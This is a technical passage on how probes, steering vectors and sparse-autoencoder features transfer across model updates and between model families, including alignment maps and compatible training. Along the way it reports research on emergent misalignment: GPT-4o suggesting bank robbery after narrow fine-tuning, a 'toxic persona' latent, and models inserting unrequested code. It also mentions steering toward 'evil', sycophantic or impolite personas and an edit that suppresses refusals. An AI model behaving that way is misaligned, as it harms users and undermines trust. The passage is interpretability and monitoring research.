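Even with this correction, Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose c again when they moved from base models to chat models. For OLMo-3 7B, the value for an "evil" persona hardly changed, from 0.5 to 0.55. For Apertus-8B, it rose from 0.2 to 0.5 for sycophancy and from 0.15 to 0.7 for impoliteness. Keeping c at 0.15 would probably have produced much less impoliteness.

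Replacing the dictionary could change the strength of steering even if the model and the direction stayed the same, because some dictionaries have decoder directions of length 1 and others do not. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Presa and de Oliveira, 2026) reports lengths from 0.87 to 2.14 in a dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B. A program that multiplies these directions by 10 would add a vector of length 8.7 for the shortest and 21.4 for the longest.

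Presa and de Oliveira needed strengths of 8 to 14 in Llama and 200 to 1,200 in Gemma 2 9B. Gemma's much larger activations are a more likely reason than the different decoder lengths, to which they mainly attribute the gap. Their formula divides each direction by its length before applying the strength, so decoder length can't explain the difference. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports that the average variance of a coordinate was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in the newer Gemma-3 12B. The typical spread is therefore about 0.1 in Llama and 63 to 84 in Gemma.

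Strong steering might also disturb the output because the added vector is large, whatever its direction. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested this by adding other vectors of the same length. In a Llama model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.824 on a normalised scale, while four other directions scored between −0.316 and 0.085. The effect was more specific to the intended direction in some models than in others, so this control is worth repeating after an update.

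### OpenAI's persona features

The best-known case of a steering vector keeping its effect across model versions comes from OpenAI. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) examines why fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data can make it behave badly in general. For example, after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

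The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using text from its pretraining data. They then applied this SAE, without retraining it, to the chat version of GPT-4o and to copies of the chat version that they had fine-tuned on good or bad advice. To find the latents behind the bad behaviour, they:

- ran 44 test prompts through the models before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much their activity had increased;
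- steered the chat model with each of the top 1,000 latents, at 0.4 times the typical activation length;
- took the 40 latents that caused the most misaligned answers and tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, keeping the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

They focused on the ten latents with the strongest effects. The strongest was latent #10 (its rank in the list, not its index in the dictionary). In pretraining text, it fires most on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the others represent kinds of sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

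Adding the toxic persona direction made the ordinary chat model answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it suppressed misaligned answers in the fine-tuned models. The ten latents worked across several fine-tuned models, though the effects differed between latents. The toxic persona latent increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm latents caused factual errors. The change in the toxic persona latent's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the main set of fine-tuned models.

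This is strong evidence that a direction learned from a base model can still control behaviour after chat training and further fine-tuning. But the researchers picked these ten latents because they worked in the later models, so we can't infer what share of the dictionary would work. They also chose the strength separately for each latent, and again when suppressing misalignment, so they did not test a fixed strength.

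Wang and colleagues caution that they compared models only before and after a brief fine-tune, and that longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders. All the models come from one base model. The study therefore gives no reason to expect the toxic persona direction to work in a successor trained from scratch.

Presa and de Oliveira also reused features within one lineage, using a dictionary from the base Llama model to steer the chat version. A panel of five language models judged that single latents could produce 24 of 27 emotions in the chat model's writing. Another latent switched the prose from naming a character's feelings to showing them through physical reactions.

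### Unchanged vectors on related models

Sinii and colleagues measured how much of a steering vector's effect remains when it is used in a different model. They trained a set of vectors for each of several related models, with one vector per layer, and then swapped the sets between models without adjusting them. In the table, 1 means that another model's vectors improved maths scores as much as the model's own vectors did, 0 means no improvement, and a negative value means that the scores got worse.

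| Vectors from | Used in | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Chat | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Base | Maths | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Chat | Base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Maths | Base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Chat | Maths | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Maths | Chat | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

Steering vectors moved from a base model to its chat version, a common kind of update, kept between 55% and 94% of the gain. Vectors moved in the other direction kept much less. The worst results came from moving vectors between the maths and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which are separate branches of the same family. Those vectors either had almost no effect or did harm.

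Part of the reason may be that if a vector works by prompting a useful opening, it might not help a model that already starts its answers well or prefers a different opening. The vector for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly made the model start its answer with "To", and adding this word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the same gain. In Llama, the favoured word was "Step".

The evidence is more encouraging for personas. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B and used them to steer the finished chat model. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 on each trait. Vectors extracted as early as 0.22% of the way through pretraining still worked, and later ones generally worked better.

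These early vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the vector from the end of pretraining. Cosine similarity is evidently a poor guide to whether steering will work, perhaps because several directions can produce the same behaviour. When the researchers extracted the "evil" vector from the final base model in three different ways, the three vectors had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, yet all of them worked. Their side effects differed, however. One raised the trait score by an average of 12.8 points, with answers that scored 56 out of 100 for coherence. Another raised it by 12.2 points, with answers that scored 72.

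Chat training also weakened some of the vectors. Supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage, weakened only the impoliteness vectors. The "evil" and sycophancy vectors weakened mainly during direct preference optimisation, a later stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. In the chat version of Apertus, "evil" vectors from before 13 trillion training tokens had almost no effect, although vectors for the other traits generally still worked.

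Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* that persona vectors trained on Llama-2-7b-chat also worked on Vicuna, another chat model from the Llama family, and on a version of Llama fine-tuned for Chinese. They trained each vector to make answers with the desired trait more likely and answers with the opposite trait less likely, instead of subtracting average activations.

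When a steering vector fails after a model update, the cause may be a change of task rather than the update. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors without changing the model. Traits were much weaker in summaries and emails than in responses to the original style prompts. A fair test of an update therefore uses the same tasks on both versions.

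### Steering built into the weights

Developers can also build steering into a model before releasing it, and users may then fine-tune the result. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether the effect lasts. They found a direction d for brief answers and changed the matrices W that write to the residual stream:

W′ = W + a d dᵀW

This multiplies the component of the matrix's output along d by 1 + a. They then fine-tuned five edited models in two ways, with supervised training on a general instruction dataset and with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The table gives the average length, in tokens, of answers to prompts asking for a brief summary.

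| Model | Original | With the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

The effect survived RLHF in every model. After RLHF, the edited models averaged 59.4 tokens and the unedited models 95.9, so RLHF alone explains little of the brevity. Supervised fine-tuning left the three Llama models as brief as before or briefer, but Qwen3 lost 71% of the effect and SOLAR lost all of it. The two kinds of training used different data, so the difference in results may not come from the training method. An edit that suppressed refusals also lasted better under RLHF than under supervised fine-tuning.

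Glass and colleagues attribute such losses to how strongly the training data and method work against the steered behaviour. That doesn't explain why the same supervised data preserved brevity in three models and undid it in two. In all their experiments, fine-tuning reversed less than 1% of the edit itself. Inspecting SOLAR's weights would have shown the edit almost intact, even though the model's answers had returned to their original length.

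Glass and colleagues did not test quantisation, which may alter a model less than the changes they tested. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) found that centred kernel alignment changed by an average of only 1.4% at 8 bits and 4.2% at 4 bits across 16 models. But Shire and Kim's thresholds failed on models with almost identical geometry, so the steered output still needs testing even when alignment barely changes.

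### Why a good probe may not steer

Checking that a probe for the same concept still works is not a reliable substitute for generating text with the steering vector and judging it, because the best direction for detecting a concept is often a poor one for changing it.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (s + n, n), where s is 1 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones, and n measures how formal the text is. The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first leaves s. The difference between the average positive and negative activations is (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) raises s by 1 and doesn't change n. Adding the probe's weights raises s by 2 but also lowers n by 1, so the text becomes less formal as well as more positive.

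Sadeghi and Becker tested whether this happens in real models, using a family of directions that runs from a probe to a difference of averages:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects for that variation, as a good probe does, while a very large λ gives the direction of Δμ. They measured how well directions across the whole family detect and steer truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models. To compare directions fairly, they set each one's strength so that it changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

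At the layer chosen in advance, the best probe was never the best steering direction, and steering always worked better with a direction closer to the difference of averages. This pattern held in 59 of 60 cases when the layer varied. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of averages, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when probing and steering used matched texts. When a fitted map carried them over to another model, probes usually kept more of their performance than steering vectors did.

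A probe can also detect something that the model doesn't use. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing Where Validation* (2026) examined directions that predict whether a model will abandon its answer. Removing a direction with a probe score of 0.632 or 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, although even the lower score was clearly better than chance. Removing one that scored 0.778 reduced the rate of answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a safe cutoff, but the results suggest being wary of weak probes.

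Choosing the direction in another way doesn't always help. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe could predict whether a model was about to answer correctly. The author tried seven ways of using this signal to steer the model, including the probe's own weights, a difference of averages and three trained adapters. The outputs changed, but none of the methods consistently improved the answers. One adapter had earned higher rewards during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size.

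## Translating old handles to a new model

A frozen handle becomes useless when a release changes the width of the activations or the directions that represent concepts. Its owner can then build a new handle or translate the old one. Programmers face the same choice when a library changes, and they often write an adapter, a thin layer of code that converts old-style requests to the new form so the rest of the program can stay the same. For a handle, the adapter is an alignment map between the old model's activations and the new model's.

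Duan's repair for stale probes was an adapter of this kind, fitted between a model and a fine-tuned copy of it. It is less obvious that a map can work between two models that share no weights. If it can, it would save a lot of labour, because one pair of maps works for every handle at a given layer. A team with 200 probes and steering vectors wouldn't have to collect new examples for each one.

### Fitting a map

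To fit a map, researchers run the same texts through both models and record a pair of activations for each text. The texts need no labels. If the models have different tokenisers, their tokens don't line up, so researchers usually keep one vector per text from each model. Sadeghi and Becker use the activation at the last token. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses the highest value each coordinate reaches in the text.

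Ridge regression then looks for the matrix M and offset b that minimise

Σ ‖h_new − M h_old − b‖² + α‖M‖²

The second term penalises large entries in M, and one chooses α by testing on texts left out of the fit. The method assumes only that each coordinate of the new activation is roughly a weighted sum of the old coordinates. M may rotate, stretch or shear the space, and the two models may have different widths. Allowing all this means fitting a very large number of unknowns. M has 16.8 million entries when both models have width 4,096. Sadeghi and Becker fitted theirs on 12,800 Wikipedia texts and used another 3,200 to choose α.

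The orthogonal Procrustes method makes the much stronger assumption that the two spaces differ only by a rotation or reflection. It centres both sets of activations, computes the matrix of covariances between new and old coordinates, and factorises it as U S Vᵀ. The map is then M = U Vᵀ, which omits S to remove all stretching. If the widths differ, the map either places the smaller space inside the larger one without distorting it or projects the larger one onto the smaller.

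The stricter assumption can give better results. Puri and colleagues fitted maps between a labelled dictionary for Gemma-2 2B and layer 19 of the chat version of Llama-3.1 8B, then checked how highly each map ranked the right Llama neuron for each of 454 concepts. The score in the table is 1 if the right neuron always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

| Texts used to fit the map | Procrustes | Linear regression without a penalty |
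|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 50,000 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 100,000 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| 500,000 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Regression got worse with more data, which is unusual. Larger samples may include more latents that fire only a few times, and regression can give these latents large, unreliable weights. A ridge penalty would limit those weights, so the result is more a reason to avoid plain regression than to avoid ridge. Ten thousand texts were enough for a fairly good map, and running that many short texts through a model takes little time.

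### Why probes and steering vectors translate differently

A steering vector δ is a displacement, so what matters is how far the new activation moves when the old one moves by δ:

M(h_old + δ) + b − (M h_old + b) = Mδ

The offset cancels, and the translated vector is Mδ.

A probe w turns an activation into a score. In the new model only h_new is available, so one has to write the old activation in terms of the new one. This takes a reverse map, h_old ≈ N h_new + c, which researchers fit in the same way with the two models exchanged. Substituting it into the score gives

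w·h_old ≈ w·(N h_new + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_new + w·c

The translated probe therefore has weights Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is the transpose of N. The constant w·c shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect AUROC, but an owner who leaves it out of the score has to subtract it from the threshold.

Suppose the new model doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, so M = diag(2, 0.5) and N = diag(0.5, 2). The direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5) as a steering vector and (0.5, 2) as a probe, which are about 62 degrees apart.

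Using the steering translation for a probe, or the probe translation for steering, gives wrong results. With probe weights (1, 1), the old activations (3, 1) and (1, 4) score 4 and 5. In the new model, these activations become (6, 0.5) and (2, 2). The weights (0.5, 2) again give 4 and 5, but the weights (2, 0.5) give 12.25 and 5, which reverses the ranking. For steering, adding (2, 0.5) in the new model corresponds to adding (1, 1) in the old one. Adding (0.5, 2) instead corresponds to adding (0.25, 4), which is a quarter of the intended push along the first coordinate and four times the intended push along the second.

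If M is a pure rotation, Nᵀ equals M and the two rules give the same vector. The further M is from a rotation, the more the choice matters.

### Maps within a family

The two rules come from *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* by Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), who moved handles between smaller and larger models in the same family. They fitted both maps together, penalizing them whenever one failed to undo the other. To measure how much a map loses, they ran a text through the early layers of one model, translated the result, and used the other model's later layers to finish the prediction.

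With the map from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, the next-token loss rose from the medium model's own 2.77 to 3.08, almost exactly the small model's 3.07. This is about the best one could hope for, because a map can't supply information that the small model never computed. With the map from Gemma-2 2B to 9B, the loss rose from 2.36 to 3.28, well above the 2B model's own 2.52, so this map lost a good deal of information that the 2B model had computed.

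On average over eight classification tasks, probes translated from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M were about as accurate as probes trained directly on Pythia-160M. Steering vectors that switch the language of a reply gave mixed results when translated from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one. For some languages, the translated vector worked about as well as the larger model's own, but for others it had almost no effect.

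Translating a latent requires both the forward and reverse maps, because its encoder row detects the feature and its decoder direction writes it back. Chen and colleagues translated whole dictionaries by passing the encoder through the reverse map and the decoder through the forward map. The translated dictionary for Gemma-2 9B left up to 42% of the variation in activations unexplained, partly because it can detect and write features only within a 2,304-dimensional part of a 3,584-dimensional space.

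A translated dictionary works better as a starting point for training. With the Pythia pair, a dictionary initialized from a translated one reached about 90% explained variation with 30% to 50% less computation than one initialized at random. Its directions also turned less during training. As with refitting an old dictionary, this would probably preserve more of the old numbering than starting from scratch, but not necessarily the meaning of each latent.

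### Maps between developers

Sadeghi and Becker tested the two rules in November 2026 on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3 12B, which come from different developers. They translated truthfulness and sentiment handles between the models in every direction, for a total of 12 cases, and compared each with a handle built directly on the receiving model. For probes, they measured the share of above-chance AUROC that the translated probe retained. If the model's own probe scores 0.97 and the translated one 0.90, the share is 0.40/0.47, or 85%. For steering vectors, they measured the share of the effect that the translated vector retained, matching strengths as in their single-model tests.

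The table gives the results for truthfulness, including what happened when the researchers deliberately used the wrong rule.

| From | To | Probe, right rule | Probe, wrong rule | Steering, right rule | Steering, wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Qwen | 81% | 62% | 64% | 61% |
| Llama | Gemma | 89% | 10% | 44% | 30% |
| Qwen | Llama | 83% | 74% | 54% | 39% |
| Qwen | Gemma | 88% | 10% | 53% | 21% |
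| Gemma | Llama | 91% | 83% | 62% | −13% |
| Gemma | Qwen | 89% | 87% | 69% | −3% |

Across the 12 cases, probes kept 81% to 91% of their performance and steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect. The steering vector did worse than the probe in 11 cases. Using the wrong rule did the most harm to probes moved into Gemma and steering vectors moved out of it. Gemma's own steering direction for truthfulness barely works as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.596, so Gemma's directions for reading and writing are unusually far apart.

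The advantage of probes over steering vectors is smaller than the AUROC scores suggest. AUROC can't exceed 1, so a probe that starts near the ceiling can lose much of the gap between its two groups and still score well. When Sadeghi and Becker measured that gap, translated probes kept 65% to 79% of it and beat steering in 9 of the 12 cases, but 9 of the 12 were inconclusive under the categories they had set in advance. The difference was clearer for a third concept, whether the model lacks an answer to a question, where probes kept 89% to 96% and steering vectors kept 30% to 79%.

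Some of the steering loss may also come from the maps. They explained 48% to 70% of the variation in activations on held-out neutral texts, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Fitting the maps on texts closer to the handle's actual use might help. Until someone tries this, a translated handle's failure is weak evidence that the new model lacks the concept. The same doubt applies to the features that Jiralerspong and Bricken judged exclusive to Qwen or Llama, because they based that judgment partly on the failure of translated directions.

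A pure rotation (a Procrustes map) was enough for most of the probes, which kept 80% to 95% in 10 of the 12 cases. The other two cases were sentiment probes moved into Gemma, which kept only 57% and 76%. Sadeghi and Becker did not try steering with this map.

A translated vector can also work without resembling the vector it replaces. The sentiment directions translated into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own sentiment direction, yet they steered at 72% and 70% of its strength. A test based only on cosine similarity would have rejected both.

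### A labelled dictionary as a hub

If every release needs a map from every earlier one, the number of maps grows quickly, reaching 10 for five releases. Puri and colleagues avoid this by mapping each new model to one fixed, labelled dictionary, which they call a Concept Atlas. Their atlas is a published dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B.

A user chooses latents by their labels. For "dogs and cats", Puri and colleagues selected latents 6772, 1089, 12082 and 13747, set them to 1 and all others to 0, and used the map to turn these values into a direction in Llama. They then added the direction to Llama's activations and rescaled the result to the activations' original length. When asked for a joke, the model told one about a cat that joined a band to be the "purr-cussionist". Each latent number keeps its meaning because the atlas stays fixed.

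To measure how much weaker steering becomes when vectors are translated from the atlas, the researchers used example texts to build two sets of steering vectors for ten such topics. They built one set directly in Llama and the other in the atlas, then translated the atlas set to Llama. A language model judged whether the continuations of 32 short openings were on topic. The score is the percentage of the possible improvement that steering achieved, so raising on-topic texts from 10% to 55% would score 50.

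| Llama layer | Llama's own vectors | Translated vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 | 2.9 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 2.6 |

On average, the translated vectors were 5.6 points behind Llama's own, but that includes layer 3, where neither set works well. At layer 19, where Llama's own vectors work best, the gap was more than 14 points. The larger gap is probably more relevant to someone choosing a layer for actual use. The test also used the best of several strengths for each vector, so it doesn't show that an old strength setting would still work.

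Single latents translate less precisely than broad topics. Puri and colleagues picked 100 atlas latents at random and measured how well the translated versions identified the sentences on which the original latents fire. The average AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86 for nearly all the models and layers they tried. This is good enough to be useful for searching a model for a concept, but few people would want to run a monitor with an AUROC in that range.

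### Mixing several layers

All the maps so far connect one layer of the old model with one layer of the new. So does the map in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* by Oozeer and colleagues (2025), an influential early study of the approach. They tested it partly by replacing an activation in the receiving model with a translated one and measuring how much the next-token predictions changed. Someone must choose the layers before making such a map, and relative depth is only a rough guide.

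*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom et al., October 2026) introduces MATCHA, a method that learns which layers correspond between two models. MATCHA builds each target layer's activation from a weighted mixture of the source model's layers. It might use 20% of layer 11, 50% of layer 12 and 30% of layer 13. A small attention network calculates the weights for each prompt, and a second network, shared by all layers, converts the mixture into the target model's coordinates.

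Sudakov and colleagues trained maps to translate activations between all 42 ordered pairs of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using about a thousand conversations. For most target layers, the map used a band of neighbouring source layers around the same relative depth. Restricting each target layer to its single best source layer made the translation much worse. For pairs of similar size, the correct activation was the nearest match to the translated one 83% of the time, compared with 73% for a map that fixed the correspondence between layers by relative depth. The gains were largest between models from different families.

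In the test of probes, the old probe is unchanged and the map translates each new activation into a form the probe can use. The probes detected false answers to trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69, depending on the relative sizes of the two models. Fixing the layers by relative depth gave 0.65 to 0.66. The improvement is small, and probes with scores this low would make poor monitors. Translated steering also worked better with MATCHA than with the alternatives.

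One drawback of MATCHA is that its map isn't linear. An owner can fold a linear map into a probe's weights once, as Nᵀw, and then discard the map, whereas MATCHA has to run every time the probe does. Each run takes only about 0.06 milliseconds, but it requires recording the activations of every layer instead of one.

### When the translated direction isn't what works

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) shows how easily a translated steering vector can appear to succeed for the wrong reason. Syed fine-tuned four small chat models from different families on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models then inserted unrequested code into their answers. For each model, Syed subtracted the average activation before fine-tuning from the average after it, and steered against the resulting direction. This removed stray code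 from between 21 and 51 of 115 answers.

Syed then used ridge regression to translate each direction into the other three models. Six of the 12 translated directions also worked, each removing stray code from between 13 and 46 answers. For example, Qwen's direction reduced the number of Llama answers with stray code from 79 to 33. Taken alone, these numbers could suggest that the models share a direction for misalignment.

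However, all six translated directions failed when Syed compared them with controls. He repeated each test with a random direction, a direction at right angles to the translated one, and a direction from the wrong source, all of the same length. A case passed only if every control achieved less than half the reduction that the tested direction did. When Syed steered the models with their own directions, three of the four passed, and the result for Gemma depended on the random seed.

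The translated vectors probably suppressed the code simply by being long enough to disrupt whatever the model was doing. A random vector as long as Llama's own misalignment vector did almost nothing in Llama, but a random vector as long as a translated one also suppressed the code. The random vectors in the Atlas-Alignment test had little effect, so the success of translated steering there is more convincing.

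A shared direction may still exist despite Syed's result, because the maps came from the same 115 prompts, which is very few for spaces with more than a thousand dimensions. Syed also used translated directions to classify activations, but translated them with the forward map, which is the rule for steering rather than classification. Accuracy in Gemma was 23%, 90% or 93% depending on the source, and the lower bound of each confidence interval was 20% or less. Sadeghi and Becker used the same rule, and their probes collapsed in a newer Gemma model.

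### Describing activations by their angles to anchors

A different approach does without a fitted map. Moschella and colleagues proposed in 2023 that one could describe an activation by its relations to a fixed set of examples, called anchors, instead of by its coordinates. For k anchors with activations a₁ to a_k, the description of h is a list of k angles:

rᵢ = arccos( h·aᵢ / (‖h‖ ‖aᵢ‖) )

These relative representations don't change if a model rotates its whole space. In the earlier toy case, the new model rotates "cat", "dog" and "tax" by 90 degrees. If "cat" and "tax" are the anchors, "dog" is 37 degrees from "cat" and 53 degrees from "tax" in both models, so a probe that takes these two angles as input gives the same score in each. Each representation also has k entries, whatever the width of the model.

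Angles do change if the new model stretches the old space unevenly. If it doubles the first old coordinate and halves the second, "dog" ends up 11 degrees from "cat" and 79 from "tax". The method therefore makes much the same assumption as Procrustes, but it doesn't need to find the rotation.

Bakker and Louizos used this idea in October 2026 to move probes between models. They join the activations of all layers into one long vector before computing the angles, which avoids having to match layers between models. They train the probe on one model's angles and freeze it. To use it on another model, they run the 300 to 600 unlabeled anchor texts through that model once. By contrast, ordinary probes performed at chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even though the two models have the same width and number of layers.

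The table gives the share of above-chance AUROC that the frozen probes kept, compared with anchored probes trained on the receiving model.

| What the probe predicts | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Which option the model will choose in a quiz | 99.1% |
| Which option is correct | 90.7% |
| Whether a maths solution will turn out correct | 88.1% |
| Whether a reply is unsafe | 85.0% |

For each new model, Bakker and Louizos picked the source probe that had transferred best among the other models, so these averages depend on a choice that an owner with only one old probe doesn't have. For maths, averaging over all source probes instead lowers the AUROC from 0.780 to 0.752 and the share kept from 88% to 79%. The losses were also larger when measured by how many cases a probe caught at a 10% false-positive rate, which is closer to how a monitor works.

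The averages also hide some complete failures. On two-option questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, moved probes scored 0.731 on average, compared with 0.891 for probes trained on the receiving model. Most of the gap came from Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate model on these questions. Every probe moved into it performed near chance, even though the property was easy to read from its activations with a probe trained on it. The same thing happened with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on maths, where the moved probe scored 0.524 and probes trained on the model scored about 0.785.

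Capability seems to matter, but it isn't the whole explanation. On a general-knowledge test, a probe from a 1B Llama model scored 0.948 on a 70B one, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the 70B model itself. A probe moved from the 70B model to the 1B model scored near chance. But GPT-OSS-20B is not a weak model, and quiz probes transferred well to it. It is the only model in Bakker and Louizos's maths tests that sends each token through a selection of specialised subnetworks, but they say they can't tell whether this explains its maths results.

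In the tests on fine-tuned and quantised Qwen2.5 models, anchored probes lost less performance than ordinary ones, and angles across all layers worked better than angles at a single layer. An update usually leaves most relations between texts intact, so applying the method to an updated version of the same model is easier and perhaps more practical than applying it to a different model.

### What an adapter needs and who has to maintain it

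Fitting a map requires activations from both models on the same texts, so anyone fitting one must keep the old model or at least its saved activations. With anchors, they need only the anchor texts, the frozen probe and access to the new model's activations. Customers of a hosted model can't use either method, so the provider would have to supply the adapter. With open weights, anyone can fit an adapter, but many teams may fit the same one separately.

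Adapters can also form a chain, from the first release to the second and from the second to the third, but the losses compound. If each step kept 85% of above-chance AUROC, three steps would keep about 61%. Mapping every release directly to the original model, or to a hub such as the atlas, avoids this as long as the reference still describes the newest models well. The reference would lack any feature that appeared only in later models.

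If an interface needs a new adapter for every release, whether it counts as stable depends mostly on who does the work. If the provider shipped a tested adapter with every model, owners could fairly call the interface stable, much as Linux developers can keep a file's format the same while changing the code behind it. If each owner has to fit and check an adapter after every release, the handle is portable, which is useful, but the provider hasn't kept the interface stable.

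Even an alignment map supplied by the provider would be harder to check than a software adapter. Code that turns a numeric postcode back into text either works or has a bug that someone can find. An alignment map is an estimate that may work for sentiment and fail for maths, and an owner can't tell from the fit itself where it fails. The researchers found the failures on TruthfulQA and GPT-OSS-20B only because they had labelled examples from the receiving models. An owner therefore needs labels to check whether a moved probe still works, even though moving it doesn't require them.

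An owner who has labels can train a new probe instead, and for many properties the old labels remain valid. A harmful prompt is harmful whichever model processes it, so the owner can run the original training prompts through the new model and refit the probe in minutes. Translation makes more sense when the training data is private or lost, or when the labels depend on the model, as they do for a probe that predicts whether the model's answer will be right. When labels depend on the model, someone has to generate and grade new answers after every release, and a translated probe can serve until that is done.

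## Training a new model to keep old directions

Owners wouldn't need adapters if the provider trained each new model so that old handles still worked on it. This would move the work to the provider, the only party that controls training, but it would also add a second training goal, which might make the new model worse.

### Compatible vectors in image search

Image search systems have the same problem. An encoder turns every stored picture into a vector, and the system answers a query by finding the stored vectors closest to the query's vector. A new encoder arranges its vectors differently, so switching to it means re-encoding every stored picture, sometimes billions of them.

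Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, trained new face encoders that work with the old stored vectors. The old encoder came with a classifier that named the person in each picture. They froze this classifier and trained the new encoder E, along with its own classifier, to minimise

loss = L(C_new, E) + λ L(C_old, E)

Here L is the usual classification error and λ weights the second term. That term is low when the old classifier can correctly identify people from the new encoder's vectors. The old classifier works much like a set of frozen probes, one for each person.

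The old encoder was trained on half of the people in the training data, and the new encoders were trained on all of them. The table shows how often each combination found the right person, with the rate of false matches held at 1%. The ranges cover three versions of the method.

| Encoder for queries | Encoder for stored pictures | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 59.3% |
| New, ordinary training | Old | 0.0% |
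| New, compatible training | Old | 67.2% to 70.7% |
| New, compatible training | New, compatible training | 73.6% to 74.4% |
| New, ordinary training | New, ordinary training | 76.9% |

Compatible training gave 45% to 65% of the possible improvement without re-encoding any stored pictures. Once the company re-encoded everything, however, accuracy was 2.5 to 3.3 points lower than it would have been without the compatibility requirement.

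Shen and colleagues tried a more obvious constraint, penalising the distance between the old and new vectors for the same picture, but accuracy on the old stored vectors was only 0.5%. They suggest that this penalty is too restrictive. For handles, this is a reason to train the new model so that the old probe gives the right output, rather than to keep every activation unchanged.

The method also worked with a wider encoder. When the new vectors had 256 numbers instead of 128, the researchers gave only the first 128 to the old classifier, and accuracy on the old stored vectors was 69.5%. A provider could try the same with a wider language model. But a small design change could break compatibility. Adding a step that removed negative numbers from the new vectors reduced accuracy to 17.7%.

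Compatibility weakened over several releases. Shen and colleagues trained three encoders in a row, each compatible only with the one before. On pictures stored by the first encoder, the second scored 39.0% and the third 36.1%, though both beat the first encoder's own 22.6%.

More recent work has reduced the performance lost by keeping a new model compatible with an old one. *RELAY* (Wang, Qin and Zhang, 2026) upgraded systems that find pictures from captions. It trained a new caption encoder to work with the old picture vectors, froze it, and then trained a new picture encoder to match. In three upgrades, before any pictures were re-encoded, the right picture came first 8.7 to 10.2 percentage points more often. After re-encoding and a final round of tuning, the systems were within one point of those trained ordinarily. However, the encoders started from pretrained models and learned only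 LoRA corrections, so the loss might be larger for a model trained from scratch.

Wang and colleagues also found that, as with monitors, scores could rank items well within a group but not be comparable between groups, in this case pictures with old vectors and pictures with new ones. With an older method, accuracy started at 61.3% and ended at 72.3%, but in between it fell to 13.8%, when only a tenth of the pictures had new vectors. Putting the scores for both groups on a common scale restored accuracy at that point to 61.4%.

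A provider could also choose the directions before training the first version. Biondi, Pernici and colleagues (2026), in *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need*, give each class a fixed direction, with equal angles between all directions, and keep some free for future classes. In two dimensions, this allows three directions 120 degrees apart. They prove that later versions are then compatible with earlier ones on average, if each update makes the classes more compact.

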